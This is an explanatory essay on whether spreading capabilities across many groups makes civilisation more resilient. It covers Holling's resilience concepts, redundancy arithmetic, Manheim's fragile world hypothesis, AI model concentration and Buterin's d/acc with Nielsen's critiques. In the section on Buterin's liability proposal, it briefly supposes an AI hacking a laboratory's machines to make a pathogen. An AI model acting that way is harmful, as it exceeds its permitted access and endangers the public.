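# Distributed preparedness: does spreading capabilities across many groups make civilisation more resilient?

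## What it means to spread capabilities, and what a technological shock is

Distributed preparedness is the proposal that many separate groups should each hold the skills, tools, stocks and institutions a civilisation needs, so that no single technological shock can remove them everywhere. For example, a country that made all its insulin in one factory would instead make it in several, run by different people in different places and perhaps using different processes.

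"Distributed preparedness" is not an established term. Parts of the idea appear under other names in research on systemic risk, defensive technology, supply chains, refuges and cultural evolution, but researchers in these fields do not always draw on each other's work. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) found only limited connections between research on how risk emerges in a tightly linked world and research on worst-case catastrophes, though the two are plainly relevant to each other.

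### Capabilities, groups and shocks

A capability is the ability to do something a society needs, such as purifying water, making antibiotics or restarting a power grid. It includes the people, knowledge, equipment and supplies needed, and losing any one of these can end the capability. Spare transformers, for example, will not restore electricity if nobody within reach knows how to install them. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical capabilities* uses the term in a related sense in British emergency planning, calling on the government to map which public, private and charitable bodies hold the capabilities that an emergency would demand.

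A group is any unit that can hold a capability and act on its own, such as a firm, city, state, community or network. A branch office that cannot work without the servers at headquarters does not count as a separate group.

A technological shock is sudden, widespread harm or disruption that comes from a new technology, the misuse of a technology, or the failure of one that society depends on. An engineered pathogen or a software fault that stopped payments across a continent would count. Slow changes, such as the decline of a trade, do not. The definition also excludes asteroids and volcanoes, although many of the same preparations would help against them. A storm that blacks out a city is a borderline case, because a natural event causes the disruption through the city's dependence on electricity.

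Artificial intelligence is one possible source of such shocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) predicts that some disruptions from AI will be discrete harms in particular domains and that others will cascade through society. It treats the cyberthreats that followed the release of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as practice for the next generation of cyberthreats.

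Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish the hazard, the event that strikes a system, from vulnerability, how the system responds. They note that early research on global catastrophes often treated risk as hazard alone. Spreading capabilities mostly affects vulnerability. For example, it will not stop a grid controller from failing, but it changes what people can still do after the failure. The important exception is a capability that can itself do harm, because giving it to more groups may make the hazard more likely.

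### Fragility and two kinds of resilience

Fragility is the tendency of a system to lose its function when something stresses it beyond what its designers planned for. Manheim notes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that engineers build fault-tolerant systems to tolerate the faults they expect, often with only the minimum backups those faults require. Such a system can run for years without trouble and still have no backup for a fault that nobody foresaw.

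Resilience is the capacity to withstand a shock, adapt to it and recover from it. Much of the modern use of the word goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) proposed that ecologists distinguish resilience, the ability to absorb change and persist, from stability, the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates.

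Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare for decades, then multiplies after a run of dry years and kills most of the mature balsam fir. By the time Holling wrote, there had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, but they recover during an outbreak, while young fir grows up beneath them. The forest is therefore very unstable, and Holling argued that this instability makes it very resilient.

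Two decades later Holling gave the pair the names that stuck. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, defined them as follows:

- Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance near a single equilibrium, together with the speed of return to it.
- Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system.

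The two can conflict. Wild herds once grazed the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa in intense bursts with long gaps between them. This periodically gave deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses an advantage over more productive grasses that drought kills. When ranchers replaced the wild herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density, the productive grasses took over everywhere. Output rose, but a drought that the land would once have survived could now turn it into woody scrub, possibly for good.

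The proposal to spread capabilities is mainly about resilience in the ecological sense. Its supporters worry that a sole supplier could disappear, even though a single well-run supplier may recover from an ordinary breakdown faster than ten small ones would.

The analogy is limited because a budworm forest persists through the mass death of its fir trees, and no one would call a society resilient if it persisted that way. For people, the severity of the loss and the time to recovery also matter, so the definition used here includes withstanding and recovering as well as adapting. Resilience can also be harmful. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* gives the example of fossil fuel economies, which resist beneficial changes. It also distinguishes specific resilience, to one kind of disruption such as flooding, from general resilience, to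 many kinds. Pursuing specific resilience can reduce general resilience. In Nepal and Spain, for example, rice-farming systems adapted to fairly predictable fluctuations became vulnerable to slower social and ecological change.

Writers on infrastructure adopted Holling's vocabulary early. Lindseth traces one route in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, through *Brittle Power*, in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling among those who inspired it.

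### Four things that "spreading" can mean

Spreading a capability can mean having more copies of it, more varied methods, more independent owners, or more distance between sites. Nuclear engineers call the first two redundancy and diversity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines redundancy as having alternative systems, identical or not, so that any one can do the job whatever happens to the others. Diversity means that those systems also differ, for instance in working principle, manufacturer or design team, so that they are less likely to fail from a common cause.

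Each kind of spreading guards against its own sort of trouble. A second copy helps when a part wears out. A different method helps when the design itself is flawed, independent ownership helps when an owner goes bankrupt or makes a bad decision, and distance helps against fire and flood. A town's water supply can have any one of them and lack the other three:

| What the town has more of | How the water arrives | What can still go wrong |
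|---|---|---|
| Copies | One utility runs two identical plants side by side, and either can supply the whole town | A flood, a shared design flaw or one bad order stops both |
| Methods | One utility runs a river plant and a well field on one site, each meeting half the demand | Neither can carry the town if the other stops |
| Owners | Three companies serve three districts, and all buy their water from one plant | The plant stops and all three run dry |
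| Distance | One utility's intake, treatment plant and pumping station stand miles apart, and the water must pass through each in turn | A failure at any of them empties the taps |

A power failure at the waterworks in Richmond, Virginia, in January 2025 illustrates the difference. The city had copies: a second power feed, backup generators and two parallel treatment plants. The Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), prepared by the engineering firm SEH, describes what happened. At about 5:45 a.m. on January 6, during a winter storm, the site lost its main power, and the switch to the second feed failed. Someone had to start the generators by hand, but the night shift had no qualified electrical staff. Power was out for about an hour and twenty minutes.

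During that time, gravity kept pushing water through the filters into the clearwell, an underground tank for filtered water. The battery units that should have closed the valves also failed, and the overflow flooded the underground rooms that held pumps and electrical equipment. The second plant gave less protection than a fully separate one would have, because the clearwells were connected and trouble in one could reach the other. Normal production did not return until January 9, and the city kept its boil-water advisory in place until January 11.

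The utility had left the batteries off its maintenance schedule, and SEH named the failure to test them as the cause of the crisis. One organisation's habits had therefore weakened several backups at once, and more equipment under the same management might not have helped. Separate ownership did not protect the neighbours either. According to Axios' *Timeline* (2025), the crisis affected hundreds of thousands of residents in five localities because their water systems were interconnected.

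Connections between groups can also help them recover from a shock. Holling's 1973 paper describes a laboratory experiment with a predatory mite and the plant-eating mite it hunts. When both could move freely through a small enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the experimenters put up barriers that slowed movement between patches without stopping it, predator and prey persisted together. Holling attributed this to migrants from thriving patches, who could resettle those where a population had died out. The experiment proves little about cities, but human groups also need enough separation that a shock does not cross between them and enough contact that the survivors can help the rest rebuild.

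### The basic arithmetic

The case for spreading has a simple mathematical core. Suppose a shock arrives and each of *n* groups loses a capability with probability *q*. Suppose also that the losses are independent, meaning that a loss in one group makes a loss in another no more likely. The probability that every group loses the capability is then *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all lose it) = *q*ⁿ

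With one group and *q* = 10%, the society has a one-in-ten chance of losing the capability altogether. With four such groups, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. Each further group divides the chance by ten.

This large gain from a few extra groups deserves some suspicion, partly because the formula covers only total loss. The chance that at least one of the four groups loses the capability is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so spreading makes local losses more common but total loss much rarer. That is a good exchange only if the surviving groups can supply or retrain the others. If the town's water had to pass through four such units in a row, any one failure would cut off the whole supply, and the chance of that would be about 34%.

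Dividing a capability may also change *q*, because four small groups may each be weaker than the one large group they replace. If *q* rose to 60% for each, the chance of losing everything would be about 13%, higher than the original 10%.

The assumption of independence is the most disputed part. Manheim accepts that several large failures are extremely unlikely to happen at once if failures are uncorrelated, but argues that they are becoming more correlated. Correlated failure means that several units fail together because they share a cause, a supplier or a design. The extreme case is a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Nuclear regulators pool their records of correlated failures, and Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, warn that such failures, though rare, can significantly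 affect a plant's safety systems. Even a 1% chance of a cause that disables all four groups would be a hundred times the 0.01% from the formula. A technological shock is also widespread by definition, so independence is least safe to assume in the cases the proposal is meant for.

### Five positions and four questions

Views on the proposal fall roughly into five positions. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is that technology tends to make civilisation more fragile as it grows more efficient and interdependent, so societies must deliberately invest in resilience. Advocates of widely shared defence want as many groups as possible to have protective capabilities, such as the means to detect a pathogen or repair vulnerable software. Supporters of non-proliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors hold a dangerous capability, fear that wide access also helps attackers. The philosopher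 Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the most extreme version of this fear. Defenders of trade and specialisation reply that markets already supply much of the protection, because a region in trouble can buy from regions that are not. Others want only a few well-separated reserves, which are capabilities kept ready for use after a shock but not needed in normal times.

They disagree on four questions. Do separate groups fail independently, or do they share suppliers, software and habits that would make them fail together? How much skill and efficiency does a society lose when it splits a capability among smaller groups, some of which may be too small to sustain it? Does sharing a capability help defenders more than it helps attackers? And who will keep paying for capacity that sits idle until it is needed?

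## The case that efficient technology makes civilisation fragile

David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis holds that ordinary technological development, if it continues indefinitely, will increase systemic fragility until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. In an earlier version, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, Manheim (2018) argued that ever smaller shocks, of the kind that now cause partial failures, would become enough to cause complete collapse.

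Manheim offered the fragile world hypothesis as an addition to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a civilisation may one day draw a black ball, a technology that destroys it by default. In a fragile world, useful inventions and those with mixed effects become dangerous as they accumulate and come to depend on one another, even if none of them is a black ball.

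### A system that needs every part

The hypothesis starts from a simple model, which generalises the earlier case of a town whose water must pass through four units in a row. A system has *N* components and needs all of them. Component *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, independently of the others. The system works only if every component works, so its chance of failing is

P(system fails) = 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ)

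where ∏ is an instruction to multiply the terms for all *N* components together. With 100 parts that each fail 0.1% of the time, the result is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Each part works 999 times in 1,000, and the whole works only about 905 times. With 1,000 such parts the risk of failure is about 63%.

By the same formula, more reliable parts or spares would reduce the risk. If each of the 1,000 parts failed only 0.01% of the time, the risk would return to 9.5%. If each of the original 100 parts had a spare that failed independently and just as often, both would fail together one time in a million, and the risk for the whole system would drop to about 0.01%. Adding parts makes a system fragile only when better parts and spares don't offset the added risk. Whether they do depends on what people choose to build, and most of the hypothesis is about why people will choose badly.

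Manheim gives the example of an efficient family farm, which once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make horseshoes and ploughs, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work. But the farm needed few things, some of them had substitutes, and many problems on one farm did not affect its neighbours, so a farmer could often borrow what was missing from them.

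A modern farm needs satellite positioning, the chips in its machinery and the factories that make them, an internet connection, remote servers that analyse satellite images, and people who can handle the machines, the loans and the regulations. If the servers go down, a maize farmer may not know where to water, or may be unable to run the computer-controlled irrigation. A dairy farmer who orders through online software may lose track of stocks and be unable to feed the cows. Neighbouring farms may be unable to help, because they probably depend on the same services. Even so, Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical.

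The comparison makes the old farm look somewhat more resilient than it was. Neighbours share the same weather, so a bad harvest could leave a whole district with nothing to lend. The example better supports the narrower claim that a farm now depends on many more things from far away, and that losing one of them can stop many farms on the same day.

### What the hypothesis assumes about single systems

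Manheim sets out three assumptions, because longer chains of dependence do not alone prove that fragility must grow. He accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of the three is false.

One assumption is that at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, keeps adopting technologies that raise efficiency and lower resilience. This is a modest assumption, since it fails only if new technology favours robustness in every critical domain. Distributed fault-tolerant computing, which spreads work over many machines so that the loss of a few does not matter, arguably improves both efficiency and robustness. Manheim maintains that most new technologies make systems more efficient but less robust, though he gives no count.

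Another argument is that people keep finding uses for whatever they produce, so there is never a surplus left for safety. The engineer Eric Drexler has described a "Paretotopia" in which resources outgrow demand, which would make it easy to keep backups of everything. In the economist Robin Hanson's imagined economy of emulated human minds, fierce competition would use up the surplus.

The assumption that Manheim considers most important is that fragility is hard to see. Smartphones break when dropped, but everyone knows this and plans accordingly. Fragility is worrying when engineers have trimmed a system for efficiency and the fault it cannot handle has not yet occurred. If engineers could find such faults in advance, they could replace expensive general resilience with backups against those faults. In a 2018 draft, Manheim wrote that computer simulation might make this possible.

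Staff can make up for much technical fragility by sharing information and making decisions on the spot. But automation removes people from the process, and Manheim cites Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who argues that competition forces organisations towards automation. The Richmond waterworks had backup generators on site, but nobody there was qualified to start them.

### From broken systems to collapse

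A civilisation can lose many systems and survive. For collapse, Manheim adds three preconditions:

- No simpler alternative can replace the complex systems that fail.
- Failures are rare enough that, before one happens, people build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace.
- Failures set off other failures, or strike many systems at once through something they share.

Simpler alternatives disappear through path dependence, which means that earlier choices limit later ones. When a farm buys computer-controlled machinery, it discards the old equipment, and the older workers who know how to work without computers eventually retire. Returning to old software can also be hard, even though old versions are easy to keep. An old program may run on a new operating system only through an emulator, which depends on the new system. The old operating system lacks drivers for new hardware,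 and the old hardware is hard to make because manufacturers have scrapped the production lines.

The 2018 draft has a neater but imaginary example. Suppose the protocol that carries data across a network relies on a second protocol to find routes, and the second now needs the first to set up those routes. The network runs because engineers started it before the two protocols depended on each other. If it stopped completely, they could restart it only with earlier versions of the software, which they could not send over the failed network. They could send the software by post, as long as the post and the telephones did not also need the network. Manheim could not rule out that the real international network was like this.

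Path dependence has the clearest lesson for anyone who wants to spread capabilities, which is that having many groups provides no way back to an old method if they have all moved to the newest one. A group that still uses the old method is worth much more than a manual for it, because the group also has the tools, the suppliers and the practice.

Small failures are useful because they draw attention and money to weak spots. Firms fix many weak spots before anything breaks, but they spend only what the fixes are worth to them. Failures therefore become rare but remain possible, and systems grow more complex in the years when little goes wrong. Manheim calls the result a "complexity overhang". A society that discovers the problem one step past the safe point can go back with difficulty, but if it discovers the problem four or five steps later, it will not have time to go back.

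This argument is hard to test because almost any record fits it. Frequent breakdowns would count as evidence that systems are fragile, and a long run without them would count as evidence that an overhang is building. To tell safety from overhang, researchers would have to measure something other than breakdowns, such as how long a hospital or a port can work with its software switched off.

Manheim expects more failures that cascade or coincide, because firms outsource to the cheapest and most efficient provider, which is often the same for all of them.

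### What diversity does for an ecosystem

Ecosystems also have many parts that depend on one another, yet many ecosystems absorb shocks well. Manheim, following Holling, attributes this to both redundancy and diversity, since many different species can fill the same niche. Engineers, by contrast, usually back up a system with a near copy. Programmers go further by merging duplicated code into a single function. This makes a program easier to maintain and probably less buggy, but a flaw in that function can then affect everything that uses it.

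The ecologists Yachi and Loreau (1999) gave a mathematical foundation to the insurance hypothesis in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*. The hypothesis is that having many species protects an ecosystem against a decline in its functioning, because some will keep it going even if others fail.

Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and another does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, a field of either grass averages 6 tonnes but swings between 10 and 2. A field with half of each yields 6 tonnes every year. If the grass that suits the weather can also spread into the space the other leaves, the yield may approach 10 tonnes every year. The insurance effect can therefore both steady output and raise the average. But if both grasses grew better in wet years, sowing them together would bring neither benefit.

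Ecologists call such differences in how species react "response diversity", and *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, a study of intensively managed pastures, treats them as a requirement for insurance. According to *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity*, species that look superfluous can compensate for the decline of the dominant species, because they increase when conditions favour them. Yachi and Loreau also found that beyond a certain number of species, adding more no longer raises average output, and that this number is lower when the species' responses vary more. If the same holds for human groups, a few groups that work very differently are more useful than many similar ones.

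Thirteen years later, *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* (Bouvier, Venail and colleagues, 2012) still called the field evidence for the theory scarce and controversial. It is also uncertain whether the theory applies to industries as it does to species. Grass spreads into empty ground by itself, but a factory can take over from a failed rival only if it has idle machines, trained staff and materials.

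### Requisite variety and reliance on a few AI models

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), applies the ecological argument to artificial intelligence. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that civilisation has always drawn its resilience from many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. People now increasingly hand decisions to a handful of AI models with similar designs and overlapping training data. Mistakes that were scattered across many human decision-makers then become common to a few systems, and humanity loses what they call requisite variety.

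The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) explained it with a game between a source of disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row in a table of letters, then R sees the choice and picks a column. R wins if the letter where the row and column meet is *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
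|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

No column contains the same letter twice, so R can never meet two disturbances with the same move and get the same result. With all three moves, R can secure an *a* every time. Without γ, R must accept a *b* or a *c* whenever D plays 3. With only α, each disturbance produces a different outcome, so D determines the result. In general, if D has *r* moves and R has *c*, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. For example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction and gives Ashby's law of requisite variety, that the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

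Chin and colleagues illustrate the law with heating. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Variety depends on what a system will actually do, so a strong heater set never to run at full power is no better than a weaker one. In their examples, AI affects both sides of Ashby's subtraction. It adds disturbances when fake evidence overwhelms the courts, and it removes responses when people lose skills or when firms dismiss staff in the false belief that AI can replace them.

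The law supports their argument less than it first appears to, because it concerns the number of responses available to a regulator, not the number of suppliers. A single AI model might give a small clinic many more possible responses than its staff had before, which would increase the clinic's variety even if thousands of other clinics now shared the same model's errors. Shared errors are a lack of response diversity, so the insurance hypothesis is a better foundation for the argument.

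The law also holds only when each disturbance needs its own response. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. One guest will drink the gin in the cellar and the other two will drink the sherry, so two drinks are enough for three possible guests. Buffers, which absorb disturbances passively, further reduce the need for responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment although it can only speed up or slow down its random movements. A town with a month of stored food likewise needs fewer responses to a broken supply chain.

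The evidence on concentration is indirect. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses pay to use in their own software. That figure measures sales, not how many decisions people hand over to the models or whether they could still make those decisions unaided.

Their remedies do not depend on the exact figure. Organisations should give tasks to AI in small, reversible steps and keep a way to do the work without it, which would also guard against path dependence. Society could encourage new competitors and put heavier obligations on AI companies as they become more important to the whole system, as regulators did with the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

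### Inevitable, or only possible?

Manheim grants that modern computer networks are complex without being fragile, and attributes this to deliberate design. Engineers avoid layouts that fail easily, such as simple lines and rings, and keep redundant copies of data online. He fairly points out that such designs cover only expected faults, but the example still counts against calling fragility "inevitable". Systems can be both complex and robust if people want both and pay for them, so the hypothesis is a prediction about whether people will pay for robustness.

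The argument is a forecast that depends on three assumptions and three preconditions all holding, so it is hard to be nearly certain of its conclusion. As an illustration, if each of the six had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all six being true would be about 26%. The six overlap, so the true figure could be higher.

The claim that collapse "approaches certainty" is also weaker than it sounds, because it sets no time limit. A constant 0.1% annual risk gives about a 63% chance of collapse over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand, even if fragility never grows. If the annual risk started at 0.1% but halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether the yearly risk is rising or falling, and Manheim offers examples and incentives but no measured trend.

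Arnscheidt and colleagues point to closer connections around the world, a loss of diversity, and a growing reliance on technology and organisations that no single person fully understands. For example, the yearly number of air passengers doubled from two to four billion between 2000 and 2019, and food production relies increasingly on a few staple grains, companies and countries. They conclude that these trends make a global catastrophe more likely and potentially more severe, though they don't call it inevitable. These are trends in the suspected causes of a catastrophe, and nobody has measured the risk itself.

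They also borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, a society could have fewer breakdowns every decade and still face a growing risk of disaster. Tying the ladders may even be the right choice, depending on how rare the joint fall is and how much damage it does. For civilisation, nobody knows either.

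Latent risk, another idea from Arnscheidt and colleagues, fits path dependence well. Losing a skill does no harm until the technology that replaced it fails. However, they cite Manheim on the loss of older methods, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

*Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a weaker version of the hypothesis in which collapse may be avoidable. For people whose main concern is the long-term future, collapse could still matter as much as extinction, because rebuilding a technological society even once would be very difficult, humanity might have to do it repeatedly, and the society that emerged might have much worse values. How difficult rebuilding would be is uncertain. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that most of the easily accessible fossil fuels would be gone, but that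 survivors could scavenge metals from the ruins of cities.

Manheim doubted in 2018 that a complexity overhang alone could end humanity, because some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-complete collapse of food supplies. He saw a danger that a gradual collapse would cause shortages and then fights over what was left, and that self-sufficient groups would find it harder to stay hidden in a closely connected world.

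Manheim recommends low-cost work to find and reduce fragility, and more research money for technologies that promote resilience. The possibility of collapse is enough to justify both. Giving up a lot of efficiency across the whole economy would also require evidence that the yearly risk is already high or rising.

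## The case for putting defensive capabilities in many hands

Manheim wants more research funding for technologies that promote resilience, but that leaves open who should hold them. One answer is a guardian, such as a government or a trusted company, that keeps the best tools and protects everyone else. Advocates of widely shared defence would rather have households, firms, cities and small countries protect themselves as far as they can, because they fear that a sole guardian could fail or become a threat itself.

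The best-known version of this view comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) named it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm but thinks that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction.

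Buterin wrote in the same month that the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. A few directors had made that decision based on information they kept secret. Buterin saw the same flaw in many plans to save the world, which give a small group extreme power and depend on it to use that power wisely.

### What counts as defence

Buterin calls a technology defensive when it makes protection easier than attack, ideally without a large central body doing the protecting. He sorts such technologies into four kinds:

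- Physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure more, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.
- Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local facilities could make from published instructions.
- Cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people can agree who the attacker is. One of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
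- Information defence deals with cases where people dispute who the attacker is. Buterin likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines how biological defences could work together in a 2042 pandemic. Within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Most people do nothing and rely on filtered air. About 60% put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months.

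None of these measures would stop the disease alone, but their effects multiply. Suppose each case would infect three other people. If filtered air halves that to 1.5, and masks and staying at home prevent 40% of the remaining infections, each case infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. The measures still give some protection when only some people adopt them, so no authority has to make everyone take part.

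Small groups can use many of these tools more easily than they can make them. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) gives the example of solar panels, which a small group can own but only a large one can manufacture. Dependence on the supplier is worse with Starlink, the satellite internet service that Buterin credits with helping to keep Ukraine online, because one company runs the satellites and could cut off a whole region. Solar panels keep working for decades after the factory closes, which gives their owners time to find another supplier.

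### Why easy defence favours free societies

Buterin argues that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, because a community that can protect itself need not submit to a protector. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. His examples of easy defence are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains helped people without a state stay independent. His example of hard defence is the open Eurasian steppe, which was easy to invade.

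Buterin also argues that groups without a central authority are bad at deciding whom to punish. He learned this while advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds public projects according to the donations they attract. He proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea. Defensive tools reduce the need for such decisions. More secure computers, for example, give governments less need to pursue every hacker across borders, and faster vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

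The geographical evidence is weak because Buterin chose the examples. Seas and mountains can also protect a harsh government from its enemies. The Tokugawa shoguns, for example, ruled the islands of Japan for two and a half centuries. Buterin partly anticipates this objection when he writes that he wants defence like Switzerland's, unlike that of medieval lords and their castles. A castle defended its lord very well, and it also helped him dominate the peasants outside. Easy defence favours freedom only if ordinary people can afford and control the defences.

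### An older idea about the order of inventions

Buterin traces the core of d/acc to differential technological development, a term that Nick Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom thought no ban on a technology with large commercial potential could prevent every violation, and that with something like self-replicating nanobots a single violation could be fatal. But societies can influence the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For instance, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

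Bostrom's principle is about when technologies are developed, and it would allow a single authority to provide all the protection. He listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would make rules easier to enforce. Buterin adds the condition that protection should not require giving a central authority more power.

Nielsen praised d/acc in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) for combining ideas that people often think conflict. He is more doubtful about Bostrom's older principle, and thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if determined people can get around it. For example, public opposition may have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

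He also objects that the principle treats more technology as the cure for the problems technology causes, which moves power towards the people who understand and build it. This is especially awkward for d/acc because, although anyone may copy an open-source vaccine design, most people have to trust the few who can judge whether it is safe.

In a later addition to his notes, Nielsen discusses what he calls the safety loop. Markets reward safety when harm to customers is immediate and visible. After three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year of service, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets reward safety much less when the harm is slow or diffuse, or falls on third parties. Most of the shocks that d/acc is meant for are of this kind, so its supporters cannot assume that customers will pay for the defences.

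### When a shield is also a weapon

The objection Nielsen develops furthest is that people cannot agree on which technologies are defensive. He found that some well-informed people called a technology "obviously" defensive while others called the same technology "obviously" offensive. The table below lists his five examples, and the last column describes what might happen if many groups held each one.

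| Technology | Why it looks defensive | Why it looks offensive | If many groups held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack | It deters attackers | It can destroy a country | More groups could start a nuclear war |
| Missile shield | It stops missiles | Its owner can strike first with less fear of retaliation | No single owner would have that advantage |
| Brain-computer interface | It may help people keep up with AI | Companies or governments could use it to influence people | The result depends on who controls the devices |
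| Vaccine | It prevents disease | An attacker can withhold it from a target population | Withholding it would no longer work |
| Geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate | It may limit global warming | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon | Any holder could alter everyone's climate |

Spreading a vaccine widely removes almost all of its danger, because the danger comes from one group having it while others don't. Spreading geoengineering makes it more dangerous, because the harm comes from groups that have the technology. Knowing whether harm comes from having a technology or from lacking it is more useful than labelling it "defensive" or "offensive".

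Buterin replies that "freedom" also has unclear boundaries but is still a useful idea. He thinks nuclear weapons favour attackers and nuclear power favours neither side, and he sees hard cases as a reason to understand the principle better. This reply works for air filters but less well for brain-computer interfaces, which he includes in his own programme and Nielsen considers ambiguous. Nielsen agrees that current technologies, such as safer aircraft, are often easy to judge, but the principle is meant to guide investment in new ones, whose long-run effects are hard to foresee. He recommends that independent evaluators with different views regularly judge each line of work.

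### What Buterin has added since 2023

In January 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism had come from people who work on AI safety. They argued that building all these defences might take half a century, while AI more capable than humans might arrive within a few years. Speeding up good technologies would then not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones. His original essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

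Buterin's preferred remedy is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for companies that build it or offer it as a service. He suggests extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hacked a laboratory's machines and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would share liability, so every laboratory would have a reason to secure its machines. This would spread responsibility for defence widely, though it could be harsh on small organisations that cannot afford good security. Buterin himself warns against putting liability everywhere.

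If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company.

The scheme is an odd fit with d/acc because it makes each of the three bodies a single point of failure. A chip would need all three signatures, so any one body could stop the world's industrial AI by withholding its own. Buterin describes both liability and the pause as stopgaps to buy time for better defences, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

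He also added an axis running from "survive" to "thrive", because the same tools often serve both purposes. Solar panels and batteries, for example, provide cheap energy in normal times and backup power when the grid fails.

In 2026, Buterin applied the same ideas to newer AI systems. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes his proposal that people run AI models on their own machines and use cryptography to check how the models behave. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that he expects AI to help defenders more than hackers if developers use it to prove entire programs secure. He concedes that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important.

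### One chokepoint or many steps

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar policies for different reasons. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They oppose non-proliferation policies for AI, such as requiring a licence to build powerful models or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

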